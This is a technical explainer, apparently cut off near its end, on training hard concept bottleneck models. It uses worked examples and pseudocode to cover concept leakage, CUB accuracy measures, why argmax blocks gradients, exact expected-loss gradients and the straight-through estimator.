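# Training hard concept bottlenecks: straight-through estimators and other ways to pass gradients through argmax

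## Concept bottlenecks, soft and hard

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties people have named in advance, and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include the colour of the beak and the pattern of the breast, and the label would be the species. Early systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way, until networks that predict labels directly from pixels overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern image networks and named it. They tested it on bird photographs and knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the concepts are findings such as bone spurs, and the label is a grade of arthritis.

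Concept bottlenecks are attractive because a person can read the concepts and correct them. How well this works depends on the form in which the second stage receives the concepts. A soft bottleneck passes on graded values, such as an 82% probability that the belly is yellow, while a hard bottleneck passes on a yes-or-no decision. Hard values are easier to interpret, but the step that produces them blocks the gradients that neural networks learn from. Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

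### From photograph to species

Take a photograph of a yellow warbler. The first part of the model, the concept predictor, maps the pixels to one number per concept. These numbers are logits, unnormalised scores that can take any value: positive if the concept is more likely present than absent, negative if it is more likely absent. The sigmoid function turns a logit ℓ into a probability:

σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

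A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1.5 gives 0.82, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. Almost any image network can serve as a concept predictor. Koh and colleagues resized one layer of a standard network to have one output per concept, and added a loss that pulls each output towards the annotated value of its concept.

The second part, the label predictor, computes a score for each species from the concept values. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, it is a single linear layer, so each score is a weighted sum of the concept values, and anyone can look up in the weights how much a yellow belly counts towards "yellow warbler". Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

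Suppose the concept predictor has missed the bird's main colour, an example from *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024). A user who notices the mistake sets the concept "yellow primary colour" to 1, the label predictor runs again on the corrected values, and the probability of "yellow warbler" rises. This correction is called an intervention. Users may override as many concepts as they like (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026), and they can correct the colour without knowing the species. In the basic model, an intervention changes only the concept the user sets, so confirming that the bird is mainly yellow does not change the predicted colour of its crown, though the two usually go together.

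Interventions work because the photograph affects the predicted species only through the concepts. If a network predicted concepts and species separately from the same features, correcting a wrong concept could leave the predicted species unchanged.

### What crosses the bottleneck

A "soft" concept bottleneck can pass either logits or probabilities to the label predictor. Koh and colleagues passed logits in their jointly and sequentially trained bird models. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses "soft" for models that pass probabilities and "hard" for models whose label predictor accepts only binary concepts. The choice affects how a user intervenes on a concept. To mark a concept as present, a user can overwrite a probability or a binary value with a 1, but no finite logit represents certainty. Koh and colleagues therefore used the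 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

A hard bottleneck needs a rule for turning a probability into a binary value. The simplest rule is a threshold, which outputs 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5 or, equivalently, when the logit is positive. The alternative is to sample the value at random, so a concept with probability 0.82 is 1 in 82% of draws. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard concepts as sampled, and Havasi and colleagues average the label prediction over 200 draws.

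Many properties take exactly one of three or more values. Suppose the concept predictor gives the beak a logit of 2 for brown, 1 for black and 0 for yellow. Softmax turns these into the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a soft bottleneck passes on all three. A hard bottleneck uses argmax to find the position of the largest logit and passes on the one-hot vector (1, 0, 0), with a 1 for the chosen value and 0 elsewhere. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) builds its whole bottleneck this way. It divides the logits into groups, one per property, sets the largest in each group to 1 and the rest to 0, and joins the resulting vectors end to end.

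A binary concept is a categorical concept with two values. Softmax over the logits ℓ and 0 gives the first value probability σ(ℓ), and argmax over the same logits is equivalent to thresholding ℓ at 0. Most of the bird experiments split beak colour into separate yes/no concepts, but thresholding can then set both "brown" and "black" to 1, or every colour to 0.

### Three training schemes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and the gradient gives how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts at the loss and works back through the network layer by layer, multiplying by each layer's derivative.

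A concept bottleneck model has two losses because its training photographs are annotated with concepts as well as labels. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, and the label loss compares the predicted label with the true one. Koh and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the two losses.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor learns from photographs and annotated concepts, and the label predictor learns from annotated concepts and labels, so that it never receives a mistaken concept until the model goes into use. Sequential training fits the concept predictor in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its actual outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

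total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss is a sum over all the concepts and the weight λ sets its importance. As λ approaches 0, the annotations cease to matter and the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

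*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes the usual trade-off between joint, independent and sequential training. Joint training often predicts labels best, but the concepts can drift from their intended meaning. Independent training preserves that meaning best, but the label predictor is trained on clean concepts and then used on noisy ones. Sequential training removes this mismatch without letting the label loss affect the concept predictor, which happens only in joint training.

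### Why anyone wants hard concepts

Havasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with soft concepts using cats and dogs. Both have fur and a tail, so the concepts "fur" and "tail" cannot tell them apart. But a concept predictor that recognises a cat can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. The label predictor can then distinguish the animals by comparing the two probabilities.

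A difference of 0.02 between two concept values can be enough for this. Suppose every cat receives 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and every dog receives 0.90 for fur and 0.92 for tail. If the label predictor subtracts tail from fur and multiplies the result by 200, its logit for "cat" is +4 for cats and −4 for dogs, and it gives the right animal a probability of 0.98. If both losses are cross-entropy, each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Lowering one concept from 0.92 to 0.90 then adds 0.022 to the concept loss, while raising the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.98 takes 0.675 off the label loss. The joint loss is therefore lower with this arrangement for any λ below about 30.

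Leakage is information about the label that the concept values carry beyond the concepts' stated meaning. It makes the concepts hard to interpret, because a user cannot tell whether 0.90 for fur is a judgement about fur or half of a code for "dog". It can also make a correct intervention produce a wrong label. Suppose a user looks at a dog, sees that it has fur, and sets "fur" to 1. The difference between fur and tail goes from −0.02 to +0.08, the logit for "cat" rises from −4 to +16, and the model calls the dog a cat with near certainty.

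Thresholding removes this code. Cats and dogs both become (1, 1), so the label predictor cannot tell them apart, which is correct when the only concepts are fur and a tail. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which uses concepts to explain a classifier's errors, trains its label predictor on hard concepts for this reason. Hard values also suit symbolic reasoning systems. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for choosing a small set of concepts, supports binary values partly for that use, although its continuous version needed fewer concepts on every dataset. The main drawback, as Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, is that hard models often lose label accuracy, because reducing a probability to 0 or 1 discards information.

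### The CUB birds and two measures of accuracy

Much of the evidence on these models comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated the photographs with 312 binary attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

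The annotations are noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which left 112 concepts. Later studies have largely followed this procedure. For interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced related concepts together, so that a user gives the wing colour once instead of answering a yes/no question for each colour.

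The majority vote makes CUB a fairly easy test. All birds of a species share the same annotated concepts, even if the photograph hides the belly or the females look different from the males, so the concepts describe the species more than the individual picture. By Havasi and colleagues' measure, the 112 concepts contain all the information about the species that the photograph does. Few practical problems will have such a complete concept list. Caltech also warns that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a large collection commonly used to pretrain image networks, so a pretrained network may already have been trained on some of the test images. This probably inflates the results of most methods to a similar degree.

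Papers report concept accuracy in two ways. Per-concept accuracy is the share of concept values that the model predicts correctly across all photographs. All-correct accuracy is the share of photographs on which the model predicts every concept correctly. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports both for the same basic model on CUB: 96.4% per concept and 36.4% all-correct. At 96.4%, the model still gets an average of about four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph. If errors were independent, only about 1.6% of photographs (0.964^112) would have none, rather than 36.4%, so the errors must be concentrated in the harder photographs.

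The average concept in CUB is absent about nine times in ten, so a model that always answered "absent" would have a per-concept accuracy of around 90%. The term "concept accuracy" is used both for this measure and for the share of photographs with every concept right, so comparisons between papers can be misleading. Koh and colleagues report a per-concept error of 3.4% for their independently trained model. Havasi and colleagues, who replicated that work, use the stricter measure and report a concept accuracy of 48.1% for the soft independent model.

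### The gradient at the discrete choice

Independent and sequential training need no special measures for hard concepts, because no gradient has to pass through the bottleneck. Havasi and colleagues train their basic hard model independently. In sequential training, the label predictor can learn from thresholded outputs while the concept predictor stays frozen.

In joint training, the gradient of the label loss can reach the concept predictor only through the threshold or the argmax, so backpropagation has to multiply by the derivative of that step. This derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the logits leaves the choice unchanged. For example, raising the logit for a brown beak from 2 to 2.01 leaves the one-hot vector at (1, 0, 0). The task gradient, meaning the gradient of the label loss with respect to the concept predictor's logits or parameters, is therefore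 also zero, and the concept predictor would learn from the concept loss alone, whatever the value of λ.

One answer is to give up joint training, which is a serious option when the dataset is well annotated. Vandenhirtz and colleagues still trained their hard-concept model jointly so that its two parts could adjust to each other. Joint training is unavoidable for models with unannotated concepts, because only the label loss can train those concepts. Havasi and colleagues add unannotated binary concepts to make up for gaps in the concept list, and Gutheil and colleagues train their bottleneck without any concept annotations. Gutheil and colleagues tried softmax in place of the hard choice, but it tended to produce blurred outputs with no clear winner. They went back to argmax and, like the other two groups, used an estimate of the gradient that plain backpropagation could not supply.

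## Why argmax and one-hot encoding block the gradient

A single concept with three possible values is enough to show where the gradient disappears. Suppose the concept predictor gives the values the probabilities π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which softmax produces from the logits ℓ = (0.916, 0.405, 0). The bottleneck passes on a one-hot vector D, and the label predictor turns it into a score using the weights v = (0, 1, 3):

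s = v·D = 0 × D₁ + 1 × D₂ + 3 × D₃

To keep the arithmetic short, the label is a number instead of a species. The correct label is 1, and the label loss is (s − 1)².

| Value chosen | Probability | Score s | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |

Argmax picks the first value, which gives a loss of 1, although the second would give a loss of 0. Raising the concept predictor's second logit by just over 0.51 would be enough to correct the mistake, because argmax would then pick the second value.

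### A flat loss with a jump

Gradient descent cannot find this improvement. If the second logit rises from 0.405 to 0.5 or 0.9, the first logit is still larger, so D stays at (1, 0, 0) and the loss stays at 1. Once the second logit passes 0.916, the value of the first, D switches to (0, 1, 0) and the loss drops to 0. The loss is therefore a step function of the second logit, with a slope of zero on either side of the drop and no defined slope at the drop itself.

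The same holds for any number of values. Argmax divides the space of possible logits into regions, one for each winner, and D is constant inside each region, which makes it piecewise constant. D changes only at the borders, where two logits tie for largest, and a network's real-valued logits almost never fall exactly on a border.

In the example, backpropagation has two factors to multiply:

∂loss/∂ℓ = ∂loss/∂D × ∂D/∂ℓ

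The first factor is 2(s − 1)v, which is (0, −2, −6) here. The second is a 3 × 3 matrix of zeros, so the product is (0, 0, 0). *Compression Through Time* (2026) likewise identifies the derivative of the discrete step as the only problematic factor in the chain when that step is the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1. Straight-through estimators replace only that factor.

JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that zero is nevertheless the correct derivative. JAX is a library that computes gradients automatically. A derivative measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas training would require knowing the effect of a change of 0.52.

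The problem long predates concept bottlenecks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) recall in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that it led researchers to replace early hard-threshold neurons with sigmoid neurons. It also affects models that convert images or sound into discrete tokens, which *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) surveys. Models that choose which question to ask next about an image have the same problem, including the one Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) built in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*.

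### What the software returns

Libraries such as JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow automate backpropagation by recording each operation as the model runs. In code, the hard choice is usually an argmax, which returns the position of the largest logit as an integer, followed by one-hot encoding, which turns that integer into a vector. The gradient is lost at the argmax because an integer cannot change by an infinitesimal amount.

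The libraries handle this differently. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* warns that a calculation that passes through an integer has no gradient. TensorFlow returns the empty value "None", or zeros if the programmer asks for them. PyTorch does not record a derivative for argmax. According to a reply in the forum thread *AUTOGRAD for the argmax function*, the developers did not implement one because a gradient that is zero almost everywhere is no use for gradient descent. For a step function with decimal outputs, JAX returns zero everywhere. At the jump, it uses the slope from the side where one exists.

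If nothing else in the calculation is trainable, PyTorch stops with an error. A concept bottleneck usually doesn't trigger this error, because the label predictor has its own trainable weights. PyTorch computes gradients for those weights and the label loss falls, so the programmer may not notice that no gradient from that loss reaches the concept predictor. Converting the integer to a floating-point number and turning on gradient tracking for it does not help, because PyTorch still has no record of how the number depends on the logits.

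### Why max and ReLU are different

Unlike argmax, max passes gradients. It returns the largest logit itself, 0.916 in the example. Raising the first logit by 0.01 raises the maximum by 0.01, so the derivative is 1 for the largest logit and 0 for the others. When several logits tie for largest, PyTorch's *torch.amax* splits the gradient equally among them.

PyTorch's max function can return both the largest value and its position, which is a common source of mistakes. In the forum thread *Custom Loss Function(derivative not implemented*, a programmer had replaced argmax with max and still got an error, because the code kept the position and discarded the value. Keeping the value would have restored the gradient, but the label predictor in a concept bottleneck needs the position, because the value 0.916 does not identify the beak's colour.

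ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in image networks, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones, and undefined at exactly 0, where the rules in PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* set it to 0. So ReLU also has a flat region and a point without a derivative, yet networks built from it learn very well, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Gradients pass through whenever the input is positive, which happens for most units on a good share of the training examples.

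A ReLU unit can still stop learning if its input is negative on every example, because its gradient is then zero. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, mention this "dying ReLU problem" as a reason to use smoother functions. Argmax always has this problem, since it has no region with a non-zero slope.

### Which parameters still learn

The label predictor learns normally because its weights come after the hard choice, so the gradient reaches them without passing through argmax. In the example, the derivative of the label loss with respect to v is 2(s − 1)D, or (−2, 0, 0), so only the weight of the chosen value changes. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 would raise that weight from 0 to 1 and bring the loss to 0.

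This fixes the wrong part of the model. The concept predictor still chooses the first value, but the label predictor now maps that value to a different score. The score is perfect for this photograph, but it will be wrong for any photograph where the first value is correct and the right answer is 0.

The concept predictor can still learn from the concept loss, because that loss compares the annotation with the probabilities before argmax. If the annotated value is the second one and the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the annotated one-hot vector: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Gradient descent therefore raises the second logit and lowers the other two.

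With a plain argmax, the concept predictor gets no gradient from the task loss, so the weight λ in the joint loss only changes the size of the predictor's steps instead of balancing the two losses. In effect, the model is trained sequentially, but with both stages running at once.

### Averaging the losses instead of the concepts

JAX suggests softmax as a smooth replacement for argmax. In the example, the label predictor would then receive (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and compute a score of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.01. But this makes the bottleneck soft, and the loss is low because the score blends three values, none of which gives 0.9 on its own. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (0.09, −0.006, −0.084), so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises mainly the third, which belongs to the worst of the three choices. This happens because the blended score is slightly too low,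 and giving more weight to the 3 is the quickest way to raise it.

It is also possible to average the losses and leave the choices discrete. Suppose the model samples the concept value from its probabilities instead of taking the largest. Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the losses of the three choices, here 1, 0 and 4. The expected loss is

E[f] = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + π₃f₃ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3

The losses are fixed numbers and the probabilities are smooth functions of the logits, so the expected loss is smooth too. If the second logit rises by 0.1, the expected loss falls from 1.30 to 1.26, while the argmax loss stays at 1.

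A single random draw is no smoother than argmax. A computer can sample by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing the first value if the number is below 0.5, the second if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise. If the number is 0.6, it chooses the second value, and a tiny change to the logits moves the two boundaries without changing that choice. Bengio and colleagues note that the derivative of a binary output is zero almost everywhere even when the calculation includes noise. Over many draws, though, moving a boundary changes how often the model chooses each value, which changes the average loss.

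The gradient of the expected loss follows from the derivative of softmax. Raising logit k increases π_k at the rate π_k(1 − π_k) and decreases every other probability π_i at the rate π_iπ_k. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding loss and adding up gives

∂E[f]/∂ℓ_k = π_kf_k − π_k(π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + π₃f₃) = π_k(f_k − E[f])

This is the exact gradient, against which one can compare any estimate. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, write it in an equivalent form, as π_k times the average of f_k − f_i over all the choices i. For the example it gives:

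- First logit: 0.5 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.15
- Second logit: 0.3 × (0 − 1.3) = −0.39
- Third logit: 0.2 × (4 − 1.3) = 0.54

Gradient descent moves against these signs, so it raises the logit of every choice that has a lower loss than the current average and lowers the rest. Each change is scaled by the choice's current probability. The three numbers add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a yes/no concept with probability p, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the loss for "yes" and the loss for "no", the form Bengio and colleagues derive.

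The first value is not the best, but its logit also rises because its loss of 1 is below the average of 1.3. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about (0.51, 0.39, 0.10) and the expected loss is 0.92, so a loss of 1 is now above average. The second step therefore lowers the first logit and raises the second past it. Argmax then picks the second value, and the argmax loss falls from 1 to 0, although it supplied no gradient at either step.

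The calculation requires the loss for every possible choice, including those the model did not make. This is easy with three values, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes/no concept.

### Sampled and deterministic choices

Minimizing the expected loss is a different problem from minimizing the loss of a model that always takes the most probable value, because the expected loss depends on all the probabilities and the argmax loss depends only on which is largest. The two losses can rank concept predictors in opposite orders. With probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), argmax picks the second value and has a loss of 0, lower than the loss of 1 in the original example. But the expected loss is 1.5, higher than the original 1.3, because the model now samples the high-loss third value more often.

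The two losses agree when the concept predictor is certain. If the most probable value has probability q, the losses differ by at most (1 − q) times the largest difference in loss between that value and any other. In the example, the first value is the most probable and the largest difference is 3, so at q = 0.99 the losses differ by at most 0.03.

The expected loss under sampling and the loss under argmax also have the same minimum if the concept predictor can assign any probabilities to each photograph. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of the individual choices, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. It equals the smallest when all the probability is on the choice with the lowest loss, which argmax then picks too. Real networks, however, share their parameters across thousands of photographs and often stop training while some probabilities are still between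 0 and 1. A model trained by sampling and then used with argmax may therefore have a higher or lower loss than it did in training.

The gradient also shrinks as the concept predictor becomes more confident. With probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the expected loss is 1.02, close to the argmax loss of 1, but the gradient for the second logit is −0.0102, compared with −0.39 before. The label loss therefore does little to correct a concept predictor that is confidently wrong, even when the gradient is exact.

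Some hard concept bottlenecks use sampled choices with a different loss. The label loss that Park gives for a hard model and the one that Vandenhirtz and colleagues minimise both average the probability of the right label over the possible concept values, then take the negative logarithm. The expected loss takes the negative logarithm for each choice and then averages, which penalises an occasional very bad choice more heavily.

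The order of averaging and computing the loss matters when the concept predictor cannot tell two photographs apart. Suppose the photographs have different labels, and the label predictor gives the first label a probability of 0.98 after one concept value and 0.02 after the other, with the reverse for the second label. Argmax picks the same concept value for both photographs, so their losses are 0.02 and 3.91, with a mean of 1.97. Sampling the two values equally often gives the same mean expected loss. If the model averages the probabilities before computing the loss, each label gets a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The concept predictor can then do better by staying uncertain than by making any fixed choice.

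## The straight-through estimator

The exact gradient of the expected loss requires the loss of every choice that the model could have made. The straight-through estimator uses only the choice that it did make. In the forward pass, the label predictor receives the one-hot vector D, as in any hard bottleneck. In the backward pass, the software treats D as if it were the vector of probabilities π, so the derivative of softmax replaces the matrix of zeros in the chain rule:

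estimated gradient = ∂f/∂D × ∂π/∂ℓ

Here f is the label loss, and ∂f/∂D is its slope at the vector that the model passed on. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) writes the second factor as diag(π) − ππᵀ, a matrix with π_k(1 − π_k) on the diagonal and −π_iπ_k everywhere else. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the slopes, multiplying out gives

estimate for logit k = π_k(g_k − (π₁g₁ + π₂g₂ + π₃g₃))

The exact gradient, π_k(f_k − E[f]), has the same form but uses losses where the estimate uses slopes. One backward pass computes all the slopes.

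The resulting gradient differs from the true derivative of the label loss, which is zero. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) calls it a "coarse gradient" and points out that it is generally not the gradient of any function. Following it is therefore not strictly gradient descent, and even a very small step may fail to lower the loss.

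### From the perceptron to Hinton's lecture

The idea is older than backpropagation. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from 1957, is a single layer that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the output is y and the right answer is t, the learning rule changes the weights in proportion to −(y − t)x. Backpropagation would produce the same rule for the squared error ½(y − t)² if the threshold had a derivative of 1. Yin and colleagues and *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) both trace the estimator to the perceptron algorithm.

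Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to networks with several layers in an online course in 2012, but accounts of his method differ. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (Bengio, 2013) cites lecture 15b and describes the method as backpropagating through a hard threshold as if it were the identity function. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach, 2020) instead cites half a minute of lecture 15d, and says that Hinton sampled the binary values in the forward pass and used the derivative of a matching smooth function in the backward pass.

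A few months after that first paper, Bengio and colleagues published an expanded version that named the estimator. They tested it on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 binary gates switch hidden units on and off and each gate is on about 10% of the time. Test error was 1.39% for gates trained with the straight-through estimator, 1.89% for gates trained with a gradient estimate that is correct on average, and 1.60% for ordinary ReLU gates. They were surprised that the straight-through gates performed well, and noted that such gates are very simple to implement.

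### One forward and one backward pass

Most code relies on stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged but blocks any gradient through it. PyTorch calls it "detach". For the three-valued concept of the running example, the calculation takes four lines:

```
probs = softmax(logits)
hard  = onehot(argmax(logits))
D     = hard + probs - stopgrad(probs)
loss  = (dot(v, D) - 1)^2
```

Liu and colleagues give the same pattern, except that they sample the one-hot vector instead of taking the argmax.

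In the forward pass, the first line gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the second gives (1, 0, 0). The third line adds the probabilities to the one-hot vector and subtracts them again, which leaves (1, 0, 0). The label predictor therefore receives a discrete vector, and the score is 0 and the loss is 1, as with a plain argmax.

The backward pass starts at the loss and arrives at D with the slope 2(s − 1)v = (0, −2, −6). D is a sum of three terms. The path through "hard" ends at the argmax, which has no useful gradient, and stop-gradient closes the path through the last term. Only the middle term, "probs", passes the slope on to the logits. The average slope is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.8, so the derivative of softmax gives:

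- First logit: 0.5 × (0 + 1.8) = 0.9
- Second logit: 0.3 × (−2 + 1.8) = −0.06
- Third logit: 0.2 × (−6 + 1.8) = −0.84

Ordinary backpropagation then continues into the concept predictor. The label predictor's weights get the same gradient as before, (−2, 0, 0), because the estimator does not change the forward values.

### Why descent favours the worst choice

Descent on this gradient lowers the first logit and raises mainly the third, which belongs to the worst of the three choices. Descent on the exact gradient would have done the reverse.

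The mistake comes from using the slope at one corner to judge the other corners. At (1, 0, 0) the score is 0 and the correct label is 1, so the slope correctly indicates that a slightly higher score would lower the loss. The third value has the largest weight, so a small step towards it would raise the score fastest. But a hard bottleneck can only jump all the way to the third value, which takes the score from 0 to 3, well past the label.

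Extending the slope in a straight line predicts a loss of 1 − 2 = −1 for the second value and 1 − 6 = −5 for the third, although a squared error cannot be negative. If these predictions replace the true losses in the formula for the exact gradient, the result is the straight-through gradient:

| Value | True loss | Loss predicted from the slope | Exact gradient | Straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
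| First | 1 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| Third | 4 | −5 | 0.54 | −0.84 |

The soft bottleneck had a gradient of (0.09, −0.006, −0.084) on the same numbers, which points in the same direction but is ten times smaller. Its blended score was already 0.9, and its gradient would have vanished once the score reached 1. With the hard bottleneck, the score stays at 0 until the choice flips, so nothing slows the third logit down.

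One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about (0.21, 0.32, 0.47), so argmax switches from the first value to the third and the loss rises from 1 to 4. At this new corner the score is too high, so the slopes reverse and the next step returns the model to the first value. On the third step the second value overtakes the first, and the loss falls to 0.

The model stays at the second value only because the loss gradient there is exactly zero. If the correct label were 1.2, the second value would still be the best choice, with a loss of 0.04, but the gradient would be (0, −0.4, −1.2) and descent would start raising the third logit again. Training can therefore recover from a wrong first step, but it may keep changing the logits after it reaches the best choice.

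### Variants that share the name

Papers use "straight-through" for several different rules. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes this ambiguity, noting that some authors mean a threshold whose derivative they set to 1, while others mean a gradient estimate derived for units that sample their output from a probability distribution.

The word "identity" adds to the confusion because it can refer to two different steps. In the code above, the slope passes unchanged from D to the probabilities and is then multiplied by the derivative of softmax to give the slope for the logits. A cruder rule passes the slope from D straight to the logits. In the example this gives (0, −2, −6), so descent still favours the third value, but much more strongly. *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) avoids the ambiguity by training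 probabilities directly, without logits, so the estimate is the slope of the loss at the sampled value.

For a yes/no concept, the code needs only small changes. The probability p = σ(ℓ) replaces the softmax, and rounding p to 0 or 1 replaces the argmax:

```
c = round(p) + p - stopgrad(p)
```

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, use an equivalent line to learn which of a trained network's weights are needed for a given task. They add noise before the rounding, so each weight is kept or removed at random during training.

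The gradient for the logit is then the slope of the loss times p(1 − p), the derivative of the sigmoid. *MuProp* (2015) defines the estimator as the slope times the derivative of the unit's mean. Bengio and colleagues tried both versions and got better results without the sigmoid derivative. They do not explain why, but it may be because the factor is small. It is never more than 0.25, and for a gate that is on 10% of the time it is 0.09, so leaving it out makes that gate's gradient about eleven times larger. Leaving it out also makes it easier for training to change a unit whose p is close to 0 or 1, since at p = 0.98 the factor is only 0.02. A higher learning rate could have made the gradient steps larger overall, but it would not have removed this extra shrinkage for confident units. Their experiment does not separate the two effects.

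That result is weak guidance for a concept bottleneck, because the gates had no annotations and nobody needed to interpret them. When p is supposed to be a calibrated probability of "yellow belly", a rule that pushes the logit equally hard at p = 0.5 and p = 0.98 may drive many concept probabilities toward 0 or 1. The exact gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is another reason to keep it.

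Other smooth functions can supply the derivative too. Yin and colleagues list the slope of ReLU, the slope of a ReLU capped at 1, and a rule for the sign function that passes the gradient only when the input is between −1 and 1. In their image experiments, the capped ReLU worked best in deeper networks, while the identity could move training from a good solution to a clearly worse one.

Softmax adds a further setting, the temperature, which divides the logits. Lower values make the probabilities sharper. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose model picks its next question about a bird from 312 attributes, use argmax in the forward pass and lower the temperature of the backward softmax from 1.0 to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, the probabilities in the running example become about (0.92, 0.07, 0.01) and the gradient becomes (0.92, −0.64, −0.27). Descent now favours the second value, which is the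 right one, but only by luck, because a low temperature favours the runner-up whether or not it is correct. If the second and third values traded probabilities, a temperature of 0.2 would push harder towards the worst choice than a temperature of 1 does.

#### Argmax or sampling in the forward pass

With argmax, the running example produces the same gradient every time. With sampling, it depends on the draw:

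| Value drawn | Probability of the draw | Slopes | Gradient for the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (0, −2, −6) | (0.9, −0.06, −0.84) |
| Second | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Third | 0.2 | (0, 4, 12) | (−1.8, 0.12, 1.68) |

When the third value is drawn, the loss reflects how bad that choice is, and the gradient then pushes strongly away from it. Argmax doesn't select the third value until its logit is the largest. But argmax trains the model in the form in which people will use it, and two runs on the same photograph give the same result.

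*End-to-End Feedback Loss in Speech Chain Framework via Straight-Through Estimator* (Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura, 2018) compares argmax with sampling in a system that resembles a jointly trained concept bottleneck. A speech recogniser turns a recording into discrete characters, and a synthesiser tries to rebuild the recording from them. The recogniser learns from correct transcriptions, much as a concept predictor learns from annotations, and also from the synthesiser's error, which reaches it through the straight-through estimator. The choice between argmax and sampling made almost no difference in this system. The best version trained on transcriptions alone got 6.43% of characters wrong, and adding the synthesiser's error reduced this to 5.75% with argmax and 5.70% with sampling. When the recogniser built on its own earlier output instead of the correct text, the error rates were 5.84%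 with argmax and 5.88% with sampling.

The match between the forward and backward passes can matter more. Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained an image classifier with eight convolutional layers and sampled binary units. Training was stable when the backward pass used the derivative of the same sigmoid that set the sampling probabilities. When it used a popular piecewise-linear function instead, the gradient estimates were much less accurate, and training diverged in two of three settings even with a smaller learning rate. Code that samples from softmax(ℓ) should therefore differentiate softmax(ℓ), unless there is a specific reason not to.

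### The sign for a single layer

Both 2013 papers state that the estimator is biased but has the right sign for a single layer of units. If so, gradient descent would move every logit in the right direction, though the size of the step could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues offer no proof, but the claim can be tested on a single binary unit.

Removing the second value from the running example leaves one binary unit h, with a score of 3h and a loss of (3h − 1)². The loss is 1 when h = 0 and 4 when h = 1. Switching the unit on therefore raises the loss by 3, so descent should always lower the probability p that it is on.

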